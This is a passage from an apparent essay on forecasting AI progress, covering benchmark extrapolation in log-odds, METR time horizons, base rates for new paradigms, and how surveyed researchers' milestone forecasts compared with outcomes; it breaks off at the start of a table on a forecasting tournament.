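Davidson's method treats every year without success the same, even if a machine came close. A forecaster who uses a trend can take near misses into account. For an AI test, or benchmark, the forecaster can measure the time from its release to its *saturation*, when scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between the best models.

Percentages are a poor scale for this, because progress looks slow near 0% and 100% even when it is steady. The usual remedy is to convert each score p into *log-odds*, ln(p/(1 − p)). On that scale:

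- from 2% to 4% is a rise of 0.71
- from 10% to 20% is a rise of 0.81
- from 10% to 12% is a rise of 0.20

Todd says his early forecasts were too low partly because he treated a rise from 2% to 4% as no bigger than one from 10% to 12%.

On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers, extrapolating in log-odds would have given a closer forecast than extrapolating in percentages. When the research group Epoch AI released it in November 2024, the best models solved under 2% of the problems. Todd reports that the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. A forecaster at the start of 2026 who assumed a starting score of 2% would have seen a rise of 3.5 in log-odds over 13 months. Extending that pace for nine more months would have given a forecast of 88%, while extending a straight line through the percentages would have given 66%.

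Models reached 94% about 22 months after the benchmark's release, but estimating a base rate requires many benchmarks. These must include ones that no model has mastered yet, because averaging only the saturated ones makes saturation look faster than it is. The average also depends on how hard designers make their benchmarks, so a series of harder ones would lengthen it even if models improved as fast as before.

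A high score on a test is also different from the milestone people care about. Todd suspected that models might master problems with known answers well before they produced original mathematics, and gave AI a 7% chance of solving a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by the end of 2027. AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026, a month after the 94% score, and Todd now calls his estimate "woefully off". The delay was short in mathematics, where a program can check many answers, but it could be much longer between doing well on a video test and working in a real kitchen.

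### Measuring the length of a task

Because benchmarks saturate, METR uses a scale without a fixed maximum, described in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Skilled people attempt a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, and METR records how long they take when they succeed. For each AI model, METR then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a task takes a person. The *50% time horizon* is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish in minutes a task that takes a person two hours.

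METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) covers 228 tasks, and put Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. The forecast that follows depends heavily on which years someone uses to measure the trend:

| Models used | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2030, if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3,800 hours, or about two years' work for one person |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 100,000 hours, or about 50 years' work |
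| Since 2024 | 89 days | 11 million hours, or more than 5,000 years' work |

Nobody should take the last row literally, but the data don't rule out the faster growth that produces it. The estimated growth rate also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, partly because GPT-4 did worse on the new set and recent models did better.

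In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling times changed by less than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. This is reassuring for extrapolation, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the slope. The slope could change if METR's stronger recruits had attempted the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether they had.

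Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of 2 minutes, although difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 was near the bottom of the easy range in 2023, so crossing it may explain some of the fast progress since then, but it can't explain all of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was already past the easy range with a time horizon of 60 minutes, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later, which implies a doubling about every 113 days.

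The horizon is also weak evidence about the household robot. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks, and it found that models did worse on messier tasks, even within software.

### When the trend changes

In early 2025 forecasters could see that progress had been faster since 2024, but not whether the faster pace would last. Todd often put his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and progress then followed the new one. This was reasonable with so few data points, but a forecast halfway between two trends will be wrong if either trend continues.

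Forecasters faced the same choice again a year later. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes her forecast of 14 January. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied just under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent acceleration was real, and gave about a 20% chance to anything above 40. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, so more than half of the doublings she expected for the year had already happened. Two weeks after her forecast, METR also published the 89-day doubling time, which implies about 120 hours by the end of the year from the same starting point.

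The evidence that the trend changed a second time, in 2026, is weaker than Cotra's surprise suggests. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so that result alone fits either trend. On FrontierMath, the log-odds rose at most about 30% faster in 2026 than in 2025. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that capabilities are "getting harder to measure". A question asked now about a 100-hour horizon may therefore be impossible to resolve.

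One response is to estimate how often trends break. If 2024 and 2026 each count as a break, there have been two in the seven years since METR's series began. At that rate, the chance of at least one more in the next four years is 1 − e^(−4 × 2/7), or 68%. Two breaks are too few to give a precise rate, and both were accelerations, but the estimate is still a reason to avoid a narrow forecast for 2030.

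LeCun's claim implies a break in the other direction, because LLMs can't both stall below human level and keep doubling their horizon indefinitely. But his claim includes no date for the stall. A forecaster who supposes he is right can still extrapolate a trend in coding or mathematics for a while, but has to assign some probability to the trend ending in each year.

### How older technology forecasts turned out

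Trends and failure counts both rely on recent AI history, which is short. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for longer records and concluded that we can learn surprisingly little from past forecasts of ten years or more. Many were too vague to judge, such as a 1964 prediction of "reliable weather forecasts" some time between 1972 and 1988. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and reviewers usually had no simple forecasting method to compare the forecasts with, so a high success rate might only mean that the predictions were easy.

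For horizons nearer to 2030, Muehlhauser relies on the psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political experts. The experts' accuracy declined towards chance on questions that ran for three to five years, but by less than Muehlhauser had expected from the usual descriptions of the result. Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project produced the first superforecasters, but most of its questions ran for only one to six months, so a superforecaster's record is indirect evidence about a four-year AI forecast.

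Studies of technology forecasts report very different success rates, largely because they define success differently. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date, so a technology predicted for five years ahead had to arrive within 18 months of that date. Of forecasts up to ten years ahead, 38% to 39% met this standard, compared with 14% of longer ones.

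Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, used a more lenient test on 81 predictions from the 1990s about the year 2020. A technology passed if somebody had built and tested a working system, offered it for sale or put it into use by then, and experts could award partial credit. The average score was 0.76. The paper appeared two years before the deadline, so technologies that arrived after it could still have raised the score. But all ten judges were civilian employees of the US Army, and the researchers dropped predictions that were too vague and didn't count technologies that nobody had foreseen.

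Questions about AI milestones usually concern whether something will happen *by* a date, so Kott and Perconti's test is the closer match. The forecasts that Fye and colleagues studied were as likely to be too early as too late, so if an expert names only a year, a sensible starting probability that the technology will arrive by then is about 50%, or lower if it may never arrive.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), by the researchers who did the work for Fye and colleagues' earlier study, covers forecasts of ten years or more in six fields. Between 33% and 36% succeeded, with no clear decline as the horizon lengthened from ten years to more than twenty. Forecasts that extended numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those based on expert opinion. The 16% figure comes entirely from one 1964 RAND Corporation study, so it shows little except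 that those experts did badly. Fye and colleagues found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

Several reviews agree that information technology is easier to forecast than machinery. Kott and Perconti's average accuracy score was 0.87 for sensing, computing and command systems, and 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by 2000. Albright had a panel judge the list for *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), and the panel found that fewer than half had come true in time. Kott and Perconti report that about 80% of the list's predictions about computers and communication were correct, and that those in other fields did much worse. Albright attributed the difference to steady trends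 in computing that forecasters could already extend in 1967.

Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the predictions. Coefficient Giving, the funder that published Muehlhauser's review, estimates that about 45% came true and says Kahn and Wiener were extremely overconfident if they meant the 90% to 95% figure as a forecast. These results suggest more caution about a robot promised for 2030 than about a mathematical result promised for the same year, as LeCun's view also implies.

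### How often the leading approach changes

The second base rate needs a list of past changes. Three are prominent since 2012:

- **2012:** a deep neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and researchers soon stopped designing by hand the visual features that earlier systems had used.
- **2017:** Google researchers published the Transformer, which replaced recurrent networks in language processing over the next few years.
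- **2024:** OpenAI released a model that it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and other developers followed.

If changes arrive at a steady average rate r per year, the chance of at least one in four years is 1 − e^(−4r). The answer depends on what counts as a change:

| What counts | Past cases | Chance of another by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Any major advance | three in 2012–2026 | 55% |
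| A new kind of network or learning system becomes dominant | two in 2012–2026 | 41% |
| An approach long out of favour overtakes the dominant one | one in 1957–2026 | 6% |

Starting the count in the year of an event inflates the first two figures. Counting from 2013 instead gives two major advances in 14 years, which lowers the 55% to 44%. The last row most closely matches LeCun's position, but it is the least certain, because a single event in 70 years is statistically compatible with a four-year chance of anything from 0.1% to 27%. Counting the turn from hand-written rules to statistical learning around 1990 as a second case would raise the 6% to 11%.

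Reasoning training doesn't belong in the last row, because developers added it to LLMs. It still counts as a major advance for forecasting purposes, since METR's trend became steeper in the same year. A change can therefore speed up milestones without showing that a rival approach was right.

These rates also cover *any* challenger. If some new kind of system has a 41% chance of taking over by 2030, and LeCun's design is one of five equally promising candidates, his has about an 8% chance of being the one that does. Its funding might make it a stronger candidate than most. Supposing that LLMs stall should also raise the figure considerably, since the labs would then have a reason to try other approaches. Even so, Ana's 40% chance that his alternative matures by 2030 is high by comparison, because it requires a particular approach to succeed on time.

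### Would needing a new paradigm put AGI far off?

Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, gave a 25% chance that a suitable new approach would appear within three to five years. He based this on *Lindy's law*, the rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. Nine years have passed since the Transformer, so the median wait for an advance of that size is nine more. For an advance the size of deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the median wait is 16 years.

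The rule assumes that the present is a random moment in the gap between two advances. If the last advance was a years ago, the chance of waiting more than t further years for the next is a/(a + t). This chance is 75% when t = a/3, which is three years for an advance like the Transformer and about five for one like deep learning. The chance of another advance by the end of 2030 is 4/13, or 31%, for the first kind and 4/20, or 20%, for the second.

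This is Davidson's formula with k = 1. Using Lindy's law therefore amounts to assuming that the next advance was certain to come in the first year. That is even more optimistic than Laplace's rule, whose 50% starting chance Davidson rejected. If a forecaster in 2017 had instead given the next advance a 50% chance of coming within nine years, k would be 10 and the 31% would fall to 4/22, or 18%. The answer also depends on which past advance the forecaster counts from. Two others on Alexander's own list give very different chances by 2030. Counting from test-time reasoning in 2024 gives 67%, while counting from the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network that he dates to 1967, gives 6%.

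Alexander expects progress to be faster than Lindy's law implies, because the number of researchers has grown so much. If that number grew by 20% a year, the next four years would contain more research than the last nine. Counting research instead of years, which is Davidson's idea, would then raise the estimated chance of an advance like the Transformer by 2030 from 31% to 57%. But most of those researchers work on LLMs. If the number working on alternatives is growing more slowly, the adjustment should be smaller.

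A discovery also takes time to produce milestones. LLMs reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, seven years after the first GPT model appeared. A successor that began in 2027 and took as long would reach a comparable milestone in 2034. Alexander replies that the computing power already exists this time, which should help with any method that runs on the same chips. It would help less if robots needed years of new physical data.

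His account of what happens after a stall raises another problem for forecasts to 2030. He expects the leading labs to avoid new paradigms while LLMs keep improving, then to spend a few months trying the proposals they already have once progress stalls. History partly supports him, because the neural networks that won in 2012 came from ideas that were decades old. But if LLMs stall only in 2029, the labs will have little more than a year to find a replacement, train it and put it into a robot. Smaller companies such as AMI may start earlier, but with less money. His argument therefore refutes the inference that AGI must be decades away, but gives much weaker support to any particular milestone by 2030.

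### How many researchers doubt that scaling is enough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed researchers for a report it published in March 2025, and 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

People sometimes go beyond the question's wording and say that three-quarters of experts believe LLMs won't lead to AGI. Someone who thinks LLMs need one more idea, such as a way to keep learning after release, could have answered "unlikely" without expecting world models to replace LLMs. The question also set no date. The survey predates most of the progress of 2025 and 2026, so some respondents might answer differently now.

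The 76% is a share of people and can't be used directly as a probability. Suppose the doubters gave scaling a 20% chance of success on average and everyone else gave it 80%. The group's average would be 0.76 × 20% + 0.24 × 80%, or about 34%, which leaves about a 66% chance that scaling fails. If Ana took that 66% as the group's probability that LeCun is right about LLMs and averaged it with her own 30%, she would move to 48%. Her overall forecast for the household robot would fall from 41% to about 36%, while her forecast supposing that LeCun is right would stay at 20%.

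## How surveyed AI researchers' milestone dates compare with what happened

How far Ana should move towards the surveyed researchers depends on how well researchers have predicted AI before. The first systematic check, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), was discouraging. It collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, more than a third of which placed its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' dates were much like those of non-experts, and then-current predictions were much like the ones that had already failed.

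Nobody could score most of those predictions, because human-level AI hadn't arrived. The same problem applies to the predictions in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reports a poll of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 about human-level AI and what would follow it. Building a track record requires milestones that are more specific and expected sooner.

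### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey sent to all 1,634 authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, of whom 352 replied. The survey covered 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving publishable theorems. Each researcher saw only a few, so each milestone was answered by between 24 and about 50 people. Some gave the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, while others gave the probability that it would be feasible by each of several fixed dates.

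One way to get a median date from such answers is to take the middle answer among the people who named a year for a 50% chance. Grace and colleagues instead fitted a curve through each person's three points, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%.

| Milestone | Middle answer | Averaged curves | Reached | Error of the middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2020 | 2019 | none |
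| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2026 | 2025 | 2020 (disputed) | 6 years too late |
| Write Python code for simple sorting algorithms | 2026 | 2024 | 2021 (disputed) | 5 years too late |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a typical person | 2026 | 2024 | 2022 (disputed) | 4 years too late |
| Answer simple factual questions better than an expert | 2021 | 2023 | 2022 | 1 year too early |
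| Answer open-ended factual questions better than an expert | 2026 | 2026 | 2022 | 4 years too late |
| Write a school history essay that earns high grades | 2023 | 2026 | 2023 | none |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2051 | 2050 | 2025 | 26 years too late |
| Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2066 | 2059 | 2026 | 40 years too late |
| Beat the best human players at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2019 | not by 2023 | at least 3 years too early |
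| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2021–22 | 2022 | not by 2023 | at least 1 year too early |

Most of the verdicts up to 2023 come from Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly*. He didn't count the Atari milestone as reached, but Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues did in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), because Google DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark in March 2020.

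The two mathematical milestones were reached later. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, on which the best human score was 90. Results in research mathematics followed within months. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes First Proof, a challenge that February in which AI models had a week to answer ten research-level questions and solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. In May, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. The conjecture had been open since 1946, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) cites the counterexample as a significant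 autonomous contribution to research. The research milestone's full wording also requires the AI to think up the theorems it proves, and to do so routinely, so a strict judge might say it has not been met.

### Two attempts to score it

Alexander reviewed the list in 2023 and found it hard not to call the dates "just right". He counted six milestones that the researchers had dated too early and six too late, and only one, Angry Birds, that had missed their 90% date. His table seems to contain eight that came late or were overdue, if a miss of half a year counts. He was especially impressed that the researchers had predicted 2023 for the school essay.

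The 2023 date is less remarkable than it looks. Only 42 people answered the question, though Alexander credits the date to a panel of 352 experts. The date also comes only from the respondents whom Grace and colleagues asked to name a year. The averaged curves, which use everyone's answers, gave 2026.

The researchers were also better at predicting how many milestones AI would reach than which ones. The median forecasts for 11 milestones were 2023 or earlier, and by Alexander's count AI had reached 11, but only five milestones were in both groups. The other six it had reached weren't expected until 2026, and it still hadn't reached six that were expected by 2023, including Angry Birds, StarCraft and laundry.

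A second analyst, posting on a forum in February 2023, calculated Brier scores. The analyst turned each milestone's three dates into one probability that it would be feasible within five and a half years of the survey, rounding down where the deadline fell between two dates. If the researchers gave 10% by year three and 50% by year ten, the forecast counted as 10%. The analyst judged that ten of the 32 milestones had happened, when the researchers had expected about nine, and then compared their score with those of altered forecasts:

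| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| The researchers' own dates | 0.21 |
| Every waiting time 1.5 times as long | 0.26 |
| Every waiting time divided by 1.5 | 0.29 |
| The same dates shuffled among the milestones | 0.31 |

A commenter objected that random guessing scores 0.25, so the researchers had barely beaten chance, but conceded after the analyst replied that the score depends on how the random guesses are made. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25. Tossing a coin to choose between 0% and 100% scores 0.5, and picking any probability in between at random scores 0.33. Picking at random from 10%, 50% and 90%, the only levels this method allows, scores 0.36.

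The analyst's arithmetic is right, but 0.25 is still the more useful comparison, because a forecaster who knows nothing can say 50% every time instead of choosing probabilities at random. A harder benchmark is a forecaster who knew that ten milestones would happen but not which ones. Giving every milestone a 31% chance would have scored 0.215, almost the same as the researchers. This benchmark relies on hindsight, and rounding made the researchers' score somewhat worse. Even so, the score is weak evidence that they could tell which milestones would come first. The shuffled score suggests more skill, but it came from a single random draw. Averaged over every possible shuffle, the same rounded forecasts score about 0.27.

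The result is also fragile. The analyst judged that AI couldn't yet write a school essay that would earn high marks. Reversing that judgment alone raises the researchers' score to 0.24, and also counting Agent57's success at Atari raises it to 0.26, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

AI's later results in mathematics make it hard to call the forecasts "just right" for the list as a whole. The median forecast in 2016 gave AI a 10% chance of matching the best Putnam entrants by 2031, and it did so in 2025. The theorem milestone was less surprising, because the researchers had given it a 10% chance by 2026.

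### The surveys of 2019 and 2022

Zhang and colleagues surveyed a similar population in late 2019 and used 296 responses for their forecasts. They repeated 18 of the 2016 milestones, and the forecast dates for 13 moved earlier. The date for a novel good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list fell from 2059 to 2034, and the Putnam date moved 29 years closer. Respondents expected the Atari milestone in 2024, but it was reached five or six months after the survey.

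Zhang and colleagues counted two of the 2016 milestones, poker and Atari, as reached by January 2022, when the forecasts implied about four. From the 2019 list they counted one, when the forecasts implied 1.65. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with so few milestones expected, the test could have detected only a very large error.

The 2022 survey did far worse. Alexander reports that it kept the 2016 wording and drew about 740 responses, mostly from new people. When he scored it a year later, nine milestones had come earlier than the researchers' median dates and none had come later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening as early as they did.

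The count of nine to none makes the forecasts look worse than they were. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, for Angry Birds, so no milestone could have been late in 2023. The misses outside the 90% range are more serious, and so are the future dates researchers gave for things AI had already done. They expected AI to win at poker in 2027, although the program Pluribus had beaten top professionals in 2019. Alexander's judges decided that ChatGPT, which appeared about three months after the survey ended, met five more milestones that the researchers had expected to take between four and ten years.

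Alexander's explanation is that people choose a waiting time that sounds right for the difficulty of the task, so a fairly hard task gets five to ten years in both 2016 and 2022. If researchers did only this, every date would have moved six years later between the two surveys. If they had a fixed year in mind for each task and had learned nothing new, no date would have moved. The typical date moved three years later, halfway between the two. So the 2016 researchers may have looked good partly because a breakthrough happened to arrive about when their usual waiting time ran out.

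Habit can't explain the answers on mathematics, though. Between 2016 and 2022, the median date for the Putnam moved from 2051 to 2027, and the one for publishable theorems moved from 2066 to 2037. The 2022 researchers have a worse reputation as forecasters than those surveyed in 2016, but they did much better on these tasks. Their dates were still too late, by two years instead of 26 for the Putnam and by 11 years instead of 40 for the theorems.

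### The surveys of 2023 and 2024

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Each milestone received around 250 estimates, so small samples no longer explain much of the error. Of the 32 milestones carried over from 2022, 21 were now expected earlier and 11 later, with forecasts moving one year earlier on average. This is a small change, given how many milestones ChatGPT had already reached before the dates forecast in 2022.

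The survey added seven milestones, including several in software. The researchers gave AI at least an even chance of building a payment website from scratch by 2028. That date was probably only a couple of years too late, since by early 2026 leading models could complete software tasks that take people several hours, by METR's measure. The researchers expected AI to need 22 years to prove publishable theorems and 27 to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem.

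Todd reports that over 1,000 researchers answered a similar question in December 2024 and that their median date for the unsolved problem was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

| Milestone | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | 2024 survey | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
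| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 2027 | | | 2025 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2066 | 2037 | 2045 | | 2026 |
| Solve a long-standing problem | not asked | not asked | 2050 | about 2054 | 2026 |

The 2016 and 2022 columns use medians and the 2023 column uses averaged curves, so the apparent shift from 2037 to 2045 may not reflect a change of opinion. The dates for the long-standing problem are also hard to compare exactly, but they didn't move closer during a year in which AI improved quickly at mathematics. That question was also easier than its usual summary suggests, because under the 2023 wording, solving any one problem was enough, whether it was a Millennium problem or one from a broader collection of unsolved problems.

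The median date was 2054, but many of the researchers may have given 2026 a probability of a few per cent. Someone who used the median as a planning date would still have been wrong by 28 years.

### How the wording changes the date

The 2016 survey defined a milestone as *feasible* if one of the best-resourced labs could have reached it in less than a year, had it chosen to. Zhang and colleagues asked instead when somebody would have *achieved it and made it public*, which a judge can check. The lack of a public achievement is only weak evidence that a task is infeasible. Perhaps nobody beat the best Angry Birds players because no leading lab seriously tried. Judging forecasts by public achievements therefore makes AI progress look slower than the survey's definition would. The milestones listed as early in the first table may have been feasible even earlier, and some listed as late may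 not have been late by that definition.

The change of wording also makes more convincing Zhang and colleagues' finding that 13 dates moved earlier between 2016 and 2019. Achieving something and publishing it should take longer than making it feasible, so the new wording alone would have moved dates later. The earlier dates must therefore reflect a real change of opinion, while dates that moved later might reflect only the new wording.

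People's answers also imply earlier dates when they are asked for the year a milestone will reach a given probability than when they are asked for its probability by a given year. The two should agree, since someone who gives 2040 as the year for a 50% chance should also give 50% as the chance by 2040. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Respondents who named a year put a 50% chance 17 years away, while the probabilities given by the others implied 34 years. Alexander found a similar gap in the 2016 answers on sorting unfamiliar images into classes. People asked for the year with a 50% chance said 2020, while people asked for the chance by 2026 said 50%.

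Describing the same achievement in different words can have an even larger effect. In 2016 the researchers expected machines to do all *tasks* better than people in 45 years, but all *occupations* in 122. The 2023 survey found a gap of nearly 70 years between the same two questions. Grace and colleagues point out that the questions differed in more than wording, because respondents considered four particular jobs before being asked about all occupations. Even so, if the wording can move the date by decades, the researchers can't have had a settled estimate.

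Grace and colleagues give equal weight to questions that ask for a year and questions that ask for a probability, because they don't know which kind is more accurate. Asking for a year produces earlier dates, so it would have given better forecasts for language and mathematics, where AI has mostly reached milestones earlier than predicted. For robots, asking for a probability could easily turn out to be more accurate.

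Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that the forecast dates also depend on which curve analysts fit to each person's answers and how they combine the curves. For the Atari milestone, averaging the curves fitted to the 2016 answers gives 2025, which was about five years too late. Using the same kind of curve but taking the median of its parameters, as Zhang and colleagues did, gives 2033, about 13 years too late.

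### Disputed verdicts

Reasonable judges read the wording of several milestones differently. One milestone was an AI that could write a sorting program when "given only" a specification and some examples of sorted lists. OpenAI's Codex could write such programs, but it had trained on public code that contained many of them. The forum analyst counted this as a success because the condition limits what the system receives when it does the task, not what it learned beforehand. A researcher at AI Impacts, the group behind the surveys, disagreed.

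In StarCraft, DeepMind's AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players but did not reliably beat the champions. DeepMind had limited how fast it could act, and without that limit it might have won. The forum analyst first counted the milestone as reached, then changed the verdict after a discussion in the comments.

These disputes shift the score of a single milestone by a few years, or change it from a success to a failure, but they can't remove errors of decades in the forecasts for mathematics milestones.

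### Who answers

When AI Impacts posted the 2023 survey results on a forum, a commenter doubted the survey's value because only 15% of the people contacted had taken it. Researchers who don't worry about AI might have ignored it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests instead that surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field. If such people were overrepresented, they still expected AI to reach mathematics milestones much later than it did.

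Grace and colleagues tried to limit the problem in 2023 by paying participants $50 and saying little about the content in the invitation. They also compared samples of people who did and didn't respond. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. Zhang and colleagues also found that academics and less-cited researchers were more likely to respond. Industry researchers may have known more about systems their companies hadn't released, which would have been a great advantage a few months before ChatGPT. But nobody has shown that their dates would have been more accurate, and most of them worked on something other than the leading language models.

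A better-chosen sample might not have helped much if the problem is that researchers know only their own speciality. Someone who works on robot arms has no particular reason to know how close AI is to winning the Putnam. The questions went to random subsets of respondents, so many answers must have come from people who had never thought about the milestone.

### How many came early, on time and late

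The count below uses the median answers from the 2016 survey and treats a milestone as on time if it came within a year of its forecast date. It follows Alexander's verdicts up to 2023 and adds Agent57 and the two later successes in mathematics. The last column covers milestones whose forecast dates hadn't passed when Alexander scored the list.

| Type of task | Early | On time | Late or overdue | Date not yet past in 2023 |
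|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Language and speech | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Mathematics | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robotics | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Images, code, music and physics | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| **All 32** | **9** | **5** | **5** | **13** |

Of the 19 milestones with a verdict, 47% came early, 26% on time and 26% late. Several of the late milestones, such as translating as well as an untrained bilingual person, have probably been reached since, so rescoring the whole list would change these shares.

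The later surveys have fewer results to judge, and those results all point the same way:

- **2019:** Atari came about four years early.
- **2022:** all 14 of the milestones counted above as early or on time came at least two years before their 2022 dates. Five of them had been reached before the survey began.
- **2023:** AI proved publishable theorems 19 years early and solved a long-standing problem 24 years early.
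- **2024:** the long-standing problem fell about 28 years early.

These figures are biased towards early arrivals, because an early milestone can be counted as soon as it arrives, but a late one can't be counted until its date has passed. Many of the dates from 2022 onwards are still ahead, so some of those milestones may yet be late.

For the household robot, the overall average is a poor guide. Moving every surveyed date earlier, because AI often arrives early, would have improved the forecasts for mathematics but worsened the one for laundry. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected folding laundry to be feasible within six years and winning the Putnam to take 35. Those surveyed in 2022 put both at 2027. AI had reached the mathematics milestone by the end of 2025. LeCun's distinction between symbols and the physical world fits this reversal well, but so does the simpler explanation that robots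 need good hands and a lot of physical training data. The robotics record consists of one overdue milestone and two whose dates hadn't passed when Alexander scored them. That gives Ana a reason not to move a surveyed robot date decades earlier, but it is too little evidence to say how many years she should add.

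## What tournaments, panels and yearly surveys got right and wrong

The surveys mostly asked researchers when milestones would be reached. Tournaments and panels more often ask for a quantity on a fixed day, such as the best benchmark score at the end of the year, so anyone can check on that day whether a forecast was too high or too low. They also let generalists and specialists answer the same questions.

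### A contest that turned on one day

Jacob Steinhardt, who leads a machine-learning group at Berkeley, set up a contest in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts. Contestants predicted the best AI score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which contains problems from contests for the best American high-school students, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. The other two tested recognising actions in videos and classifying pictures altered to fool the model.

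The contestants expected AI to score 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU by June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports actual scores of 50.3% and 68%, both far into the tails of the contestants' forecast distributions. Video scores also rose somewhat faster than forecast, but scores on the altered pictures rose more slowly than forecast.

The MATH result came out on 30 June, the day of the deadline. Until then the record had been about 7%, so if the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too optimistic. This timing partly excuses the low median, but not the narrow distribution around it. According to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. Their median would have been reasonable if they had given a sudden jump a higher probability.

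Hypermind's software limited how widely contestants could spread their probabilities. Eli Lifland, a contestant, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit had caused his miss on MMLU, but was 90% sure that the MATH result would have landed above his 95th percentile even without it. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, and that forecast was not subject to the limit. Samotsvety's 75th percentile for MATH in 2026 was about 50%, a score that AI reached four years early.

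Some forecasters did much better the following year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own probability distributions for benchmark scores in June 2023. By then GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU, and a fine-tuned version had scored 69.6% on MATH. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that these results fell at his 66th and 41st percentiles, so his median forecast was slightly too low for MMLU and slightly too high for MATH. He judged that the Metaculus crowd had done about as well, while Hypermind's forecasters had again missed badly on MMLU. Two questions are too few to establish anyone's skill, but they suggest that people who have just seen a large error can correct for it.

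### Two to three years ahead in the XPT

The XPT's forecasters made their predictions in 2022, while MATH scores were jumping. Superforecasters initially gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, and then raised their forecasts after the record went from 7% to 50%. Even so, they gave low probabilities to what happened later, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

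| Probability given to the actual outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
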